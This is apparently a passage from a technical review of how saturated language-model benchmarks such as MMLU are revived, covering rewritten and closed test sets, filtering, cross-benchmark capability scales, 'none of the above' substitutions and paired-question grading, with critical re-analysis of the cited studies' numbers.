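MMLU scores took nearly four years after the test's release to cluster around 88%. GPQA and MMLU-Pro saturated faster. GPQA came out in November 2023, and a model released 27 months later, in February 2026, scores 95% on its Diamond subset. MMLU-Pro came out in June 2024, and the best scores passed 90% within two years. Humanity's Last Exam is still useful after 22 months, at least in its refined version, where an eight-point lead on 1,000 questions is much larger than the statistical noise.

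Judging from these cases, a hard successor can probably separate the leading models for about two years, or perhaps three if the first models tested fail nearly all of it. Three tests are a small sample, and they differ in size and subject, but they suggest that a laboratory planning an expensive successor should expect to need another soon after.

### Rewriting the questions and hiding the test

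Harder questions lose their value quickly if they leak. *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by researchers at Microsoft, is meant to prevent this. Despite its name, its questions come from public web pages, not from MMLU. The researchers extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions, removed badly formed ones and duplicates, and sampled 50,000 of suitable difficulty. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude then rated these for quality and safety. The researchers kept 20,000, releasing 10,000 publicly and holding the other 10,000 as a closed test set. Developers who want a score on the closed set must submit their model.

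Since the original questions were already on the web, Zhao and colleagues also changed each one by three rules. GPT-4o rephrased the question, a program shuffled the options, and in about half of the questions "None of the other choices" replaced a random option. A laboratory can apply the same rules to an existing test, and Zhao and colleagues did so with MMLU. The table shows accuracy as they added each rule:

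| Model and questions | Original | Rephrased | Also shuffled | Also with replaced options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 88.0% | 86.1% | 85.0% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-CF | 79.8% | 78.6% | 77.9% | 73.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, MMLU | 71.4% | 68.5% | 67.3% | 62.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, MMLU-CF | 65.3% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 68.1% | 66.3% | 65.2% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-CF | 63.8% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 57.1% |

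The replaced options made the questions harder, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, so only the first two rules can help to measure contamination. Together they lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.0 points on MMLU and 1.9 points on the web questions, which were less likely to be in its training data. Zhao and colleagues attribute such losses to contamination, but the drop on the web questions means that part of the loss must have another cause, such as clumsy rephrasing. The extra loss on MMLU is 1.1 points for GPT-4o, 1.6 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, and this is a better estimate of how much memorised wording raised scores. It is still probably too low, because models may have seen the web questions too, and a model that has learned an answer can often recognise the question after rephrasing.

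A more direct test also found little word-for-word memorisation. Zhao and colleagues gave 40 models 1,000 questions without the answer options and checked whether the models reproduced the original options. On MMLU, about a tenth of the models reproduced 1 to 5% of the options, and the rest reproduced less than 1%. On MMLU-CF, every model stayed below 0.2%.

On MMLU-CF, GPT-4o scored 73.4% and o1 scored 80.3%, compared with 88.0% and 92.3% on MMLU. The top five models kept their order, while some weaker ones moved by up to seven places. Zhao and colleagues suspect contamination, but the tests differ in their questions and mix of subjects, and many of the models that changed places were only a point or two apart to begin with.

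Keeping questions closed protects them from deliberate training on the answers. It also stops outsiders from checking the answer keys, which matters because language models did most of the quality control. A question with a correct but surprising answer could easily fail a screen run by GPT-4o, and removing such questions would tend to raise GPT-4o's own score on the test. The public half allows some checking. It also helps the organisers detect leaks later, since a model trained on the public questions should do better on them than on the closed ones.

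### Removing what everyone passes

A much cheaper repair discards questions and writes nothing new. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, ran seven strong open models from different organisations on MMLU and used their answers to look for three kinds of uninformative question:

- Easy questions, which all seven models answered correctly with more than 80% confidence. The filter removes 90% of these and keeps the rest so that a future model's failures on them would still show.
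- Contaminated questions, which all seven answered correctly and with the same confidence when they saw only the options.
- Near-duplicates, which a program finds by comparing numerical representations of the questions' meaning. The filter removes half of each cluster.

Gupta and colleagues also removed exact duplicates and the moral scenarios subject, whose questions have an unusual form. In total, the filtering cut MMLU by 43%, from 14,042 questions to 8,000, mostly by removing easy questions. The contamination filter can also remove uncontaminated questions, since a model can pick the right option without seeing the question if that option stands out.

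Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 84.1% on the full test of 14,042 questions, with about 2,230 errors, and 74.3% on the filtered test of 8,000, with about 2,060 errors. Gupta and colleagues concluded that MMLU might not be saturated yet. But the filtered score is lower because roughly the same errors are divided by fewer questions, so the filter adds no evidence about which of two models is better.

Their other results fit this reading. Across 29 models, the rankings before and after filtering were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.978. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, rose only from 0.764 to 0.776, while removing the same number of questions at random raised it to 0.767. Filtering cuts the cost of running MMLU by 43% and makes gaps easier to see on a chart, but it does little to help a laboratory tell its two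 best models apart.

Filtering out easy questions can also raise the share of wrong answers in the key. Good models rarely all choose the keyed answer when it is wrong, so the filter usually keeps the question. If all of the roughly 900 faulty questions in MMLU survived, they would rise from 6.5% of the test to about 11%. Gupta and colleagues tried to remove wrong keys automatically but were not satisfied with the results, and they warn that the share of errors may grow. This may have happened in MMLU-Pro, where experts found wrong answers in about 4% of the MMLU questions that passed the first filter, compared with 1.4% of the whole MMLU test in the MMLU-Redux audit.

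### Putting old and new scores on one scale

Each replacement test interrupts the record of progress. GPT-3 and Gopher have MMLU scores, but Wang and colleagues list no MMLU-Pro scores for them. GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU in 2020 can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 72.6% on MMLU-Pro in 2024, and some old models are no longer available to run on the new test.

Models that have taken both tests can bridge the gap. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, and assume that

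score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The curve is like the one item response theory uses for a single question, but it describes a whole benchmark and has no guessing floor.

Suppose the scores of models that took both tests put the old test's difficulty at 1 and the new test's at 2.5, each with a slope of 2. Model X took only the old test and scored 80%. Solving the formula for its capability gives 1 + ln(0.8/0.2)/2, or about 1.7. Model Y took only the new test and scored 40%, which gives 2.5 + ln(0.4/0.6)/2, or about 2.3. Y is therefore stronger despite its lower score. The formula predicts that Y would score about 93% on the old test and X about 17% on the new one.

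A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. This gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch AI maintains a version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

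Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Under the formula, going from 10% to 90% on a test requires exactly twice the capability gain of going from 50% to 90%, whatever the slope. If the rate holds steady and the slope is 3, for example, the first would take about 2.7 years and the second about 1.3. A very hard test may therefore not last as long as its launch score suggests, since one that starts at 10% lasts only about twice as long as one that starts at 50%.

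The scale compares two tests through the models that took both. If those models all score near the top of the old test or near the bottom of the new one, the difference in difficulty is uncertain. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had yet done well on them. The formula also ignores guessing and faulty answer keys, since it lets scores run from 0% to 100%.

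A bigger assumption is that one number can describe a model. The formula predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks where more than 25 models had scores, explaining 71% of the variation on average. But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Linking MMLU to MMLU-Pro in this way therefore restores a record of general capability, but it can't show whether a newer model knows more about virology or law than an older one, which MMLU's subject scores were at least meant to measure.

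### What each approach costs

| Approach | Cost and expert labour | Contamination | Faulty keys | Headroom | Comparison with old scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions (GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam) | High: specialists write and review every question | Low at first, rising once the questions are public | New errors, sometimes many | Large | Only through linking |
| Old and new questions combined (MMLU-Pro) | Medium: models write distractors, experts check | Old questions may be familiar | Experts correct some, new distractors add others | Large at first | Only through linking |
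| Rewritten questions and a closed test (MMLU-CF) | Low to medium: models do most of the work | Lowest | Hard for outsiders to check | Moderate | Only through linking |
| Filtering (SMART) | Very low: seven models take the test | Slightly lower | Nearly all remain, in a smaller test | Larger only as a percentage | Easy if old answers are on file |
| Format transformation | Very low: a program changes the questions | Old questions remain recognisable | All remain | Depends on the format | Old models must take the test again |

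Filtering makes it easier than the other approaches do to compare new results with older ones. A laboratory that has stored each model's answers can compute filtered scores even for models it can no longer run. Reformatting the test requires new answers, but it keeps the same questions and subjects, so old and new scores at least cover the same material.

Format transformations are attractive mainly because they need no specialists, but for the same reason they keep every error in the original answer key. A program that adds distractors or reorders the options cannot detect that the keyed answer to a virology question is wrong, so a model that rejects that answer will lose marks in the new format too. Some of the apparent headroom would therefore be unattainable for any model.

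Cleaning the questions first avoids much of this. Experts have already checked 5,700 MMLU questions for MMLU-Redux, so a laboratory can transform only the sound ones without paying for another review. But that would leave fewer than half of MMLU's questions, which would make the random error in each score at least 1.5 times as large.

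## Changing the answer options

The easiest format changes edit only the answer options and leave the question as it is. A program can add incorrect options or replace one option with "none of the above". Both changes lower scores, but a lower score is useful only if it reflects the ability being tested.

### Adding irrelevant options

In *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, Ivanov and Volkov (2025) added city names to the answer options in WMDP-bio, the biology part of a four-option test of hazardous knowledge. Leading models typically scored 80–90% on the original. One harmless item asks which body cavity contains the pituitary gland. The original options are pleural, abdominal, cranial and spinal, and the answer is cranial. The altered version adds Kyoto, Sydney, Shenzhen, Minsk and Lagos. Ivanov and Volkov say that the cities would not confuse anyone familiar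 with biology, which seems a safe assumption, although they did not test people.

Adding cities as answer options lowered the models' scores by 9–13% relative to the original when the number of options rose from four to ten, and by 11–17% when it rose to 26. These figures are averages over three runs, with the options shuffled each time.

Adding options lowers the score a model can get by guessing, but that explains less than half of the loss. Suppose a model scores 85% with four options because it knows 80% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. With ten options it would score 82%, a relative fall of 3.5%, and with 26 it would score 80.8%, a relative fall of 5%. These figures overstate the effect, because a model that can rule out irrelevant additions, such as Kyoto in a question about body cavities, would still guess among the original four options and lose nothing.

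The rest of the loss must be some kind of distraction. One plausible cause is position bias. GPT-4o mini, for example, tends to favour the first options and avoid the last ones, and in a long list the correct answer is more often in a position the model rarely chooses. Length alone may not be enough to cause the loss. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found no loss on 20-option lists whose wrong options were all irrelevant, though removing the plausible distractors also made those questions easier.

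The cities do little to help compare models, because all the models that Ivanov and Volkov tested lost a similar share of their scores. If two models at 90% and 85% each lose 12% of their scores, they end up at 79.2% and 74.8%, and the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4.4. This leaves more room for scores to rise but doesn't make the models easier to tell apart. Ivanov and Volkov expected reasoning models to lose less but left that for later work, so their figures may overstate the effect on current models.

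### Replacing one option at random

"None of the above" is harder to ignore than a city, because it can be correct. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) uses it in a transformation that works on any multiple-choice test. For each question, a program deletes one option at random and adds "None of the above" at the end of the list. If the deleted option was the correct answer, "None of the above" becomes the key; otherwise the key stays the same. The program has to delete an option because "None of the above" would never be correct if it were added to the full list.

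The method fails when a question asks for the best answer and more than one option is acceptable. Elhady and colleagues cite a question that asks for the best definition of media convergence. The keyed answer is the merging of different forms of media into a unified digital format, and the second-best answer is the conglomeration of media outlets into large corporations. If the program deletes the first, the second becomes the best answer left, so "None of the above" would be the wrong key. WiCkeD therefore copies such questions unchanged.

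To find the single-best-answer questions, Elhady and colleagues labelled 1,000 questions by hand, had GPT-4o-mini label another 3,000, and trained a small classifier on the machine-labelled ones. It caught 98.9% of the single-best-answer questions in the hand-labelled set and flagged 20.3% of MMLU, 16.8% of MMLU-Pro and about 3–5% of three easier tests. The researchers estimate that missed questions give about 1% of the altered test a wrong key. That looks too high, because the classifier misses only about 1% of the single-best-answer questions, or around 0.2% of MMLU, and a missed question gets a wrong key only if the program happens to delete its best answer.

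Deciding which questions belong in this category is a bigger source of uncertainty. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used stricter rules, which also excluded questions whose options form a natural sequence. In one MMLU item, the options are zygote, blastocyst, embryo and fetus, and the key is fetus. If fetus is removed, embryo becomes a tempting answer because it is the stage just before. Under these rules, the average share of suitable questions ranged from 50% in social science subjects to 73% in science and maths, compared with the 80% of MMLU that WiCkeD alters. GPT-4o labelled the questions and agreed with people on only 72.4% of a 200-question sample, so these shares are approximate.

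Elhady and colleagues tested 18 open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. Each prompt contained five solved examples, so that "None of the above" would usually be the correct answer to at least one. Across five random versions of each test, the average score fell from 70.8% to 58.5%. Individual models lost between 7 and 20 points, and larger models did not consistently lose less than smaller ones.

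### What a model that never chooses "none" would score

The average fall of 12 points is hard to interpret without a baseline. A natural one is a model that never chooses "None of the above". On a four-option test, it always answers incorrectly on the quarter of altered questions where the program deleted the correct answer. It does slightly better than before on the rest, because it guesses among three options instead of four.

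On MMLU, the 18 models averaged 71.9% before the change. WiCkeD alters 79.7% of the questions and deletes the correct answer in a quarter of those, or 19.9% of the test. A model that never chooses "None of the above" would lose 71.9% of these, which is 14.3 points. If its wrong answers were blind guesses, the missing distractors elsewhere would give back about 1.9 points, for a net fall of 12.5. The same calculation for five of the six benchmarks gives the following, using results from one of the random versions:

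| Benchmark | Options | Altered questions | Average original score | Predicted fall | Observed fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 79.7% | 71.9% | 12.5 points | 11.7 points |
| MMLU-Redux | 4 | 85.3% | 67.1% | 12.0 points | 11.7 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 94.8% | 86.8% | 19.5 points | 16.1 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 96.3% | 79.0% | 14.2 points | 11.1 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 83.2% | 50.5% | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |

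On MMLU and its corrected version, the models did barely better than if they had never chosen the new option. They may still have chosen it, because correct choices on some questions could have cancelled out wrong choices on others.

The MMLU-Pro result shows that the second kind of error happens. With ten options, the program rarely deletes the correct answer. A model that failed every question whose correct answer was deleted would lose only about 4.2 points, or slightly more because some questions have fewer than ten options. The models lost 6.2 points, so at least 1.5 points must come from questions where the correct answer was still on the list.

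The same reasoning applies to the most striking change of rank, that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It averaged 74.7% on the original tests, close to the 76.8% of Llama 3.1 70B, which is ten times its size. On the WiCkeD versions it scored 54.9% against Llama's 67.0%, and fell from eighth to twelfth of the 18 models. Elhady and colleagues take such changes as new information about the models' abilities. But on MMLU alone Qwen2.5-7B lost 25.7 points, and deleting correct answers can account for at most 14.7 of them, so at least 11 points were lost on questions that still listed the original correct answer. Its instruction-tuned version was also erratic, losing 25.6 points on MMLU but only 8.0 on the corrected questions of MMLU-Redux. The new ranking probably reflects how these models handle an unfamiliar option more than what they know.

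Elhady and colleagues also let the models reason before answering. They report that scores on the three MMLU-based tests fell by an average of 5.2 points with chain-of-thought and 5.6 without it, and conclude that reasoning does not remove the difficulty. But their summary and detailed results do not match. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.7 points in the summary and about 13 in the detailed scores. The three closed models lost roughly 4 to 8 points, but the two sets of results swap the figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

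Two small models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, each lost only about 2 points with chain-of-thought. The Llama-based one fell from 85.9% to 84.6% on MMLU with chain-of-thought, and lost 6.9 points without it. A model that never chose "None of the above" would be expected to lose about 16 points, so this one clearly did choose it when it was right. The average therefore hides a large difference between models trained to reason at length and the rest.

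### Two kinds of error

WiCkeD's total score combines the ability to reject a list that lacks the answer with the ability to recognise the answer when "None of the above" is also an option. Tam and colleagues measured these abilities separately by giving 28 models three versions of suitable MMLU questions, all with chain-of-thought prompts. The models averaged 73.8% on the original questions, 35.0% when "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, and 67.4% when it replaced an incorrect one.

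Scores fell by 39 points in the second version, and strong models also lost many points. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku from 88.0% to 38.4%. Scores fell by 6.4 points in the third version, which Tam and colleagues describe as similar to the baseline. But a model that ignored the new option should have scored above the baseline, because it had one fewer distractor. In WiCkeD's mixture, three in four altered questions keep their correct answer, so the third version's loss would contribute 4.8 points and the second version's 9.7. About a third of the fall would therefore come from questions that still included the correct answer.

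Not every study finds this second loss. *LANTERN* (2026), a robustness study that includes several small models, found that most models improved slightly when "None of these" replaced a wrong option. Weak models may ignore the phrase and benefit from having one fewer option to consider.

Choosing "none" is partly a habit that training can change without adding knowledge. Tam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions with "None of the above", rewarding correct answers over incorrect ones:

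| Version of the MMLU questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| "None" replaces the correct answer | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| "None" replaces a distractor | 64.1% | 54.7% |

The training hardly changed the model's score on ordinary questions. The model became much better at rejecting a list of options that lacked the correct answer, but much worse at accepting one that included it. With the two kinds of list weighted in WiCkeD's proportions, the training would have raised the score only from 55.2% to 55.5%. It would have doubled the score on a test that always deletes the correct answer.

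The wording of the correct option can change a model's score substantially, even when the new wording has nothing to do with any of the 57 subjects. GPT-4o-mini scored 47.6% when the correct option read "None of the above" and 37.6% when it read "Answer not found".

The altered questions did separate the models more sharply. Tam and colleagues calculated how much more often the top 27% of models answered each item correctly than the bottom 27%. In science and maths, this gap averaged 37 points on ordinary questions and 47 points when "None of the above" was correct. It also widened in every other field. Part of the increase is automatic, because harder items leave more room for strong and weak models to differ. The gap also doesn't show why the models differ. If some are much more willing than others to choose "none", the questions will reliably separate them on that basis.

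### Always replacing the correct answer

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) uses a simpler rule than WiCkeD to distinguish reasoning from memorisation. In every question, it replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which becomes the correct answer. This option shares no words or concepts with the question, so a model that has memorised a link between the question and its original answer has nothing to match and has to rule out each remaining option.

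They applied this to 13,346 MMLU questions, in English and in a professional Spanish translation. They also used UNED-Access 2024, a set of Spanish university entrance questions in 11 subjects that nobody had published, of which 950 suited the method. The 16 models got no solved examples, and the prompt asked for only the letter of the answer. A selection of the English results shows how much the models differed:

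| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, replaced | UNED, original | UNED, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 29% | 52% | 26% |

On average, the models lost 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on the private questions. Across all models, tests and languages, the losses ranged from 10% to 93%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that models with large losses rely mostly on memorisation and that the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, reason better than the others. They also argue that, with suitable variations, MMLU is far from saturated.

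The results on the private questions are the best evidence that memorisation does not explain the whole loss. Models had little chance to see these questions in training, yet they lost half of their score. If memorised test items were the main cause, the loss on them should have been much smaller. The extra loss on MMLU is consistent with some contamination, but the two tests also differ in subject, difficulty and number of options.

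Sánchez Salido and colleagues cite translation as further evidence, arguing that models are less likely to have seen the translated questions and should lose less on them. On average, however, the models lost slightly more on the translated questions. The loss on MMLU was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, and the loss on the entrance questions was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

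Several models also scored far below chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9% on MMLU, which means it actively avoided the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn in training that such options are rarely correct. This explanation is reasonable, but it weakens their main inference, because a model with this habit could know every answer and still score badly. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposed a similar explanation, which its title describes. In its tests, only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored above 48.5% after the substitution, even though some prompts included solved examples in which "None of the above" was correct.

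Students also score lower when "none of the above" is the correct answer. Tam and colleagues cite a study by DiBattista and others in which the average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8%. That is a relative loss of 32%, about the same as GPT-4o's 31% on MMLU, though the students had presumably not memorised the test.

Measuring the loss as a percentage of the original score can also favor models that started with low scores. Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 40% to 29% on MMLU, a relative loss of 27.5%, which was smaller than GPT-4o's. The method would therefore rank it among the best reasoners in the study, although 29% is barely above chance.

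The prompts also affected the models unequally. Reasoning models work through a problem before giving the letter, while a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to answer at once. It lost 46 points, which shows that it handles these questions badly without time to check each option, but not how well it would do with that time. Sánchez Salido and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might give different results.

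Finally, some of the new keys are wrong. The filter removed questions whose options already included phrases such as "none of the above", but it kept those that ask for the best answer, which make up about a fifth of MMLU according to WiCkeD's classifier. On these questions, a model that picks the second-best option is arguably right but is marked wrong. If a question's original key was wrong, the new key may be wrong too, because the true answer may still be among the options. The ceiling on scores could easily be closer to 80% than to 100%, so o3-mini, at 65%, has less room to improve than it seems.

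A set in which "none" is always correct also rewards any model that chooses it whenever it is unsure. To check for this, *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark about predicting how conversations continue, adds questions whose options include the correct answer and counts how often a model wrongly chooses "None of the Above". Such errors were too rare to explain the models' high scores. *None of the Others* has no such control, although its low scores suggest that most of its models tended to avoid "none" when unsure.

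### Much smaller losses on logic exams in 2026

The same substitution had almost no effect in a more recent experiment. In *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer with "None of the Above" in each of 6,235 questions from exams such as the LSAT, the GMAT and the Chinese civil service exam. They tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The substitution was a baseline for their own method, which turns the options into logical statements.

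The models scored between 78.5% and 83.0% on the original questions. After the substitution, scores fell by 0.7 points on average and by 1.85 at most, and two models improved slightly. Shuffling the options changed scores by up to 1.7 points, so removing the correct answer had barely more effect than reordering the options. With this many questions, a single score has a standard error of about half a point, so most of the changes could be noise.

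OpenAI's o3-mini lost 24 points on MMLU in early 2025, and the larger o3 lost half a point here, but the smaller drop may not show progress because the questions are very different. A model can work out the answer to a logic question from the premises on the page and find that no option matches it, whereas a factual question requires enough confidence in what the model has memorized to reject three plausible alternatives.

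In *None of the Others*, a single model's losses varied widely by subject. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, o3-mini fell from 0.99 to 0.96 in high-school mathematics but from 0.83 to 0.41 in computer security. Tam and colleagues also found small losses in maths and large ones in subjects such as business ethics. A reasoning model from early 2025 might therefore have done nearly as well on Liu's logic questions as the models of 2026.

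The reasoning settings also differ. Liu and colleagues allowed answers of up to 65,536 tokens (pieces of text) and told the models that they could show their reasoning, while Sánchez Salido and colleagues asked for only a letter. The two studies have few models in common. Both tested a version of DeepSeek-R1, but the earlier study used a smaller one with 70 billion parameters.

Other results from 2026 show that the difficulty remains in some cases. Eltahir and colleagues removed the answers to two of every five questions about long passages and included "none of these" as an option. With reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, the models still gave a wrong answer to between 10% and 56% of the questions whose answer was missing. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made this mistake on 10% of those questions, but it more often made the opposite error, choosing "none" on 18% of the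 questions that did have an answer.

How often a model chooses "none of the above" also depends strongly on the remaining options. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), a study of decision models, the models chose it on 93–100% of lists that contained only random wrong options, but on 7–37% of lists drawn from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about videos. These models gave "None of the above" very little probability even when it was correct, and were nearly as confident in a wrong option as they had been in the right answer.

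Differences in subject, distractors and reasoning time could explain these results at least as well as the year does. Establishing a trend would require running the 2025 and 2026 models on the same MMLU questions, with the same time to reason and with the single-best-answer questions removed. The substitution barely changes leading reasoning models' scores on logic questions, so a laboratory comparing those models on such questions gains little from it.

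## Grading several questions or repeated attempts together

Scores also fall when the questions and options stay the same but a model must get several answers right to earn any credit, either on different questions or on one question asked several times. Such a score cannot exceed ordinary accuracy on the same answers, so a lower score alone does not show that the test has become harder.

### The fall that arithmetic predicts

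If a model answers a share p of questions correctly and its errors are independent, it answers all N questions in a group correctly with probability p^N. At 90% accuracy, that is 81% for pairs and 59% for groups of five. The score falls because one wrong answer fails the whole group, even though the model makes the same mistakes.

Eltahir and colleagues report the numbers needed to check this formula. For ordinary multiple-choice questions, they give both a model's accuracy and its all-correct rate, the share of question groups in which it answers every question correctly. Their best text model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, comes very close to the prediction:

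| Benchmark | Questions per group | Accuracy | Predicted all-correct rate (p^N) | Observed all-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (long passages) | 5 | 95.5% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| RACE (school reading exams) | 4 | 96.3% | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3 | 89.8% | 72.4% | 74.3% |
| GPQA | 5 | 88.7% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

On GPQA, a score of almost 89% becomes 55% with no change to any question.

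A model that scores p on single questions scores p² on pairs if its answers are independent, so it keeps a fraction p of its original score. A model at 90% loses 10% of its score, and a model at 40% loses 60%. Relative losses are larger for weaker models and harder tests even if pairing adds no difficulty.

Grouping also magnifies the effect of faulty answer keys. The MMLU-Redux audit implies a ceiling of 93.5% to 98% for single MMLU questions, which drops to between 71% and 90% for random groups of five.

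### Two ways of pairing questions

Besides adding city names to the options, Ivanov and Volkov joined questions in pairs, using two formats. For example, the question about the pituitary gland (0: pleural, 1: abdominal, 2: cranial, 3: spinal) could be paired with MMLU's question about how many numbers run from 25 to 100 (0: 75, 1: 76, 2: 22, 3: 23). In the first format, the model is given each question with its own options and replies with a two-digit number. The correct reply here is 21. In the second, the model is given both questions followed by a single list of all 16 combinations, such as "pleural, 75" and "cranial, 76", and chooses one. In both formats, a random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of getting the whole pair right.

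In the first format, models had to give the number with no explanation, so they could not work through one question before answering the other. Many models also process a two-digit number as a single piece of text. Such a model has to choose both answers in one prediction, which may be difficult even if it can answer each question separately.

Scores fell on all three benchmarks that Ivanov and Volkov tried. On WMDP-bio, smaller models lost a larger share of their scores than bigger ones. Scores also fell on GPQA, where leading models started at 40–70%. The losses were largest on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4o mini kept only a third of its original score. Ivanov and Volkov suspected that MMLU-Pro's ten answer options caused the larger losses.

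These results are hard to interpret without knowing whether they count individual questions or whole pairs. Ivanov and Volkov say that they calculated the drop per question when comparing the two formats on WMDP-bio, but they don't specify the unit for the main results on the three benchmarks, the fine-tuning experiment or their combined test, Re-MMLU. The unit matters a lot. They illustrate a drop with a model that scores 60% on single questions and 40% on paired ones, but if the 40% counted whole pairs, it would be better than the 36% (0.6 × 0.6) expected from a model that answers each question independently with 60% accuracy.

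If the main results count pairs, the scoring alone would explain much of the pattern. Smaller models would lose more because they start lower. A model with 40% accuracy on MMLU-Pro would lose 60% of its score even if pairing made the questions no harder, which is not much less than the two-thirds GPT-4o mini lost. If the main results count questions, pairing itself caused large losses. The best evidence that pairing makes questions harder is therefore the WMDP-bio comparison, where both formats caused large losses per question. The losses varied less between models with the list of combinations.

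Ivanov and Volkov also tested whether models scored lower on paired questions only because they were unused to the format. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on paired questions from WMDP's chemistry part and then tested them on the other paired benchmarks. Both models improved but still scored well below their results on single questions. The improvement suggests that part of the original loss came from the unfamiliar format, and that a developer could remove that part through training without teaching the model any biology. The remaining loss is harder to interpret because, when a pair counts only if both answers are right, a model that answers a fraction p of single questions correctly would score about p² even if it were completely used to the format.

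Showing the models four solved pairs in the prompt made no statistically significant difference for any model on any of the three benchmarks. Four examples should make the task clear, so misunderstood instructions are probably not the main cause. Fine-tuning may have helped by giving the models practice in producing two answers at once.

### Re-MMLU and the floor for small models

Resurrected MMLU, or Re-MMLU, combines Ivanov and Volkov's two changes by pairing MMLU's questions and raising the number of options from four to ten. To save computation, they tested models on tinyRe-MMLU, which they made in the same way from a small subset chosen to represent MMLU. All models scored lower than on the original. The larger models' scores remained usable and were close to their MMLU-Pro scores, while the smaller models scored below 10%.

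With ten options per question, random guessing gets 10% of individual questions and 1% of pairs right. If the tinyRe-MMLU scores are for pairs, the small models did far worse than expected, because a model that answers even 60% of single questions correctly should get about 36% of pairs right. If the scores are for individual questions, the models did worse than chance, which usually means a model is failing to give valid answers. Ivanov and Volkov think that small models cannot decode the paired questions, which is consistent with either scoring method.

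A test on which all models score near the floor distinguishes between them as poorly as a saturated one. Two small models at 55% and 70% on MMLU clearly differ in what they know, but if neither can handle the paired format, both may score around 5%. A laboratory that trains small models would therefore lose information by switching to Re-MMLU.

### A wider gap that separates no better

Grouping questions often makes the gaps between models look larger. If two models score 98% and 97% on 1,000 independent questions, the gap is 1 point and its z value (the gap divided by its standard error) is about 1.43, short of the usual 1.96. If the same answers are sorted into 200 groups of five, the all-correct rates are 90.4% and 85.9%. The gap grows to 4.5 points, but z is about 1.40. The gap is 4.5 times as wide, but its standard error is 4.6 times as large, with only 200 results instead of 1,000.

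The same thing happens for any group size. For two models with nearly equal accuracy p and independent errors, grouping multiplies z by

√( N × p^(N−1) / (1 + p + p² + ... + p^(N−1)) )

The sum in the denominator has N terms, each at least p^(N−1), so the factor is never greater than 1. For groups of five, the factor is 0.97 at an accuracy of 97.5%, 0.90 at 90% and 0.66 at 70%. Grouping loses information because a group with one mistake and a group with five mistakes both score zero.

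These z values treat the two models' results as independent. Counting only the cases where the models disagree would be more precise, but after grouping, it would also treat a group with one mistake the same as a group with five.

Grouping would nevertheless improve the test's result on the saturation index that Akhtar and colleagues propose. If the two models above were first and fifth on a leaderboard, the index would fall from 0.94 to 0.87, which moves the test from "very high" saturation to "high". The index's default setting gives test length so little weight that the penalty for having fewer groups than questions is too small.

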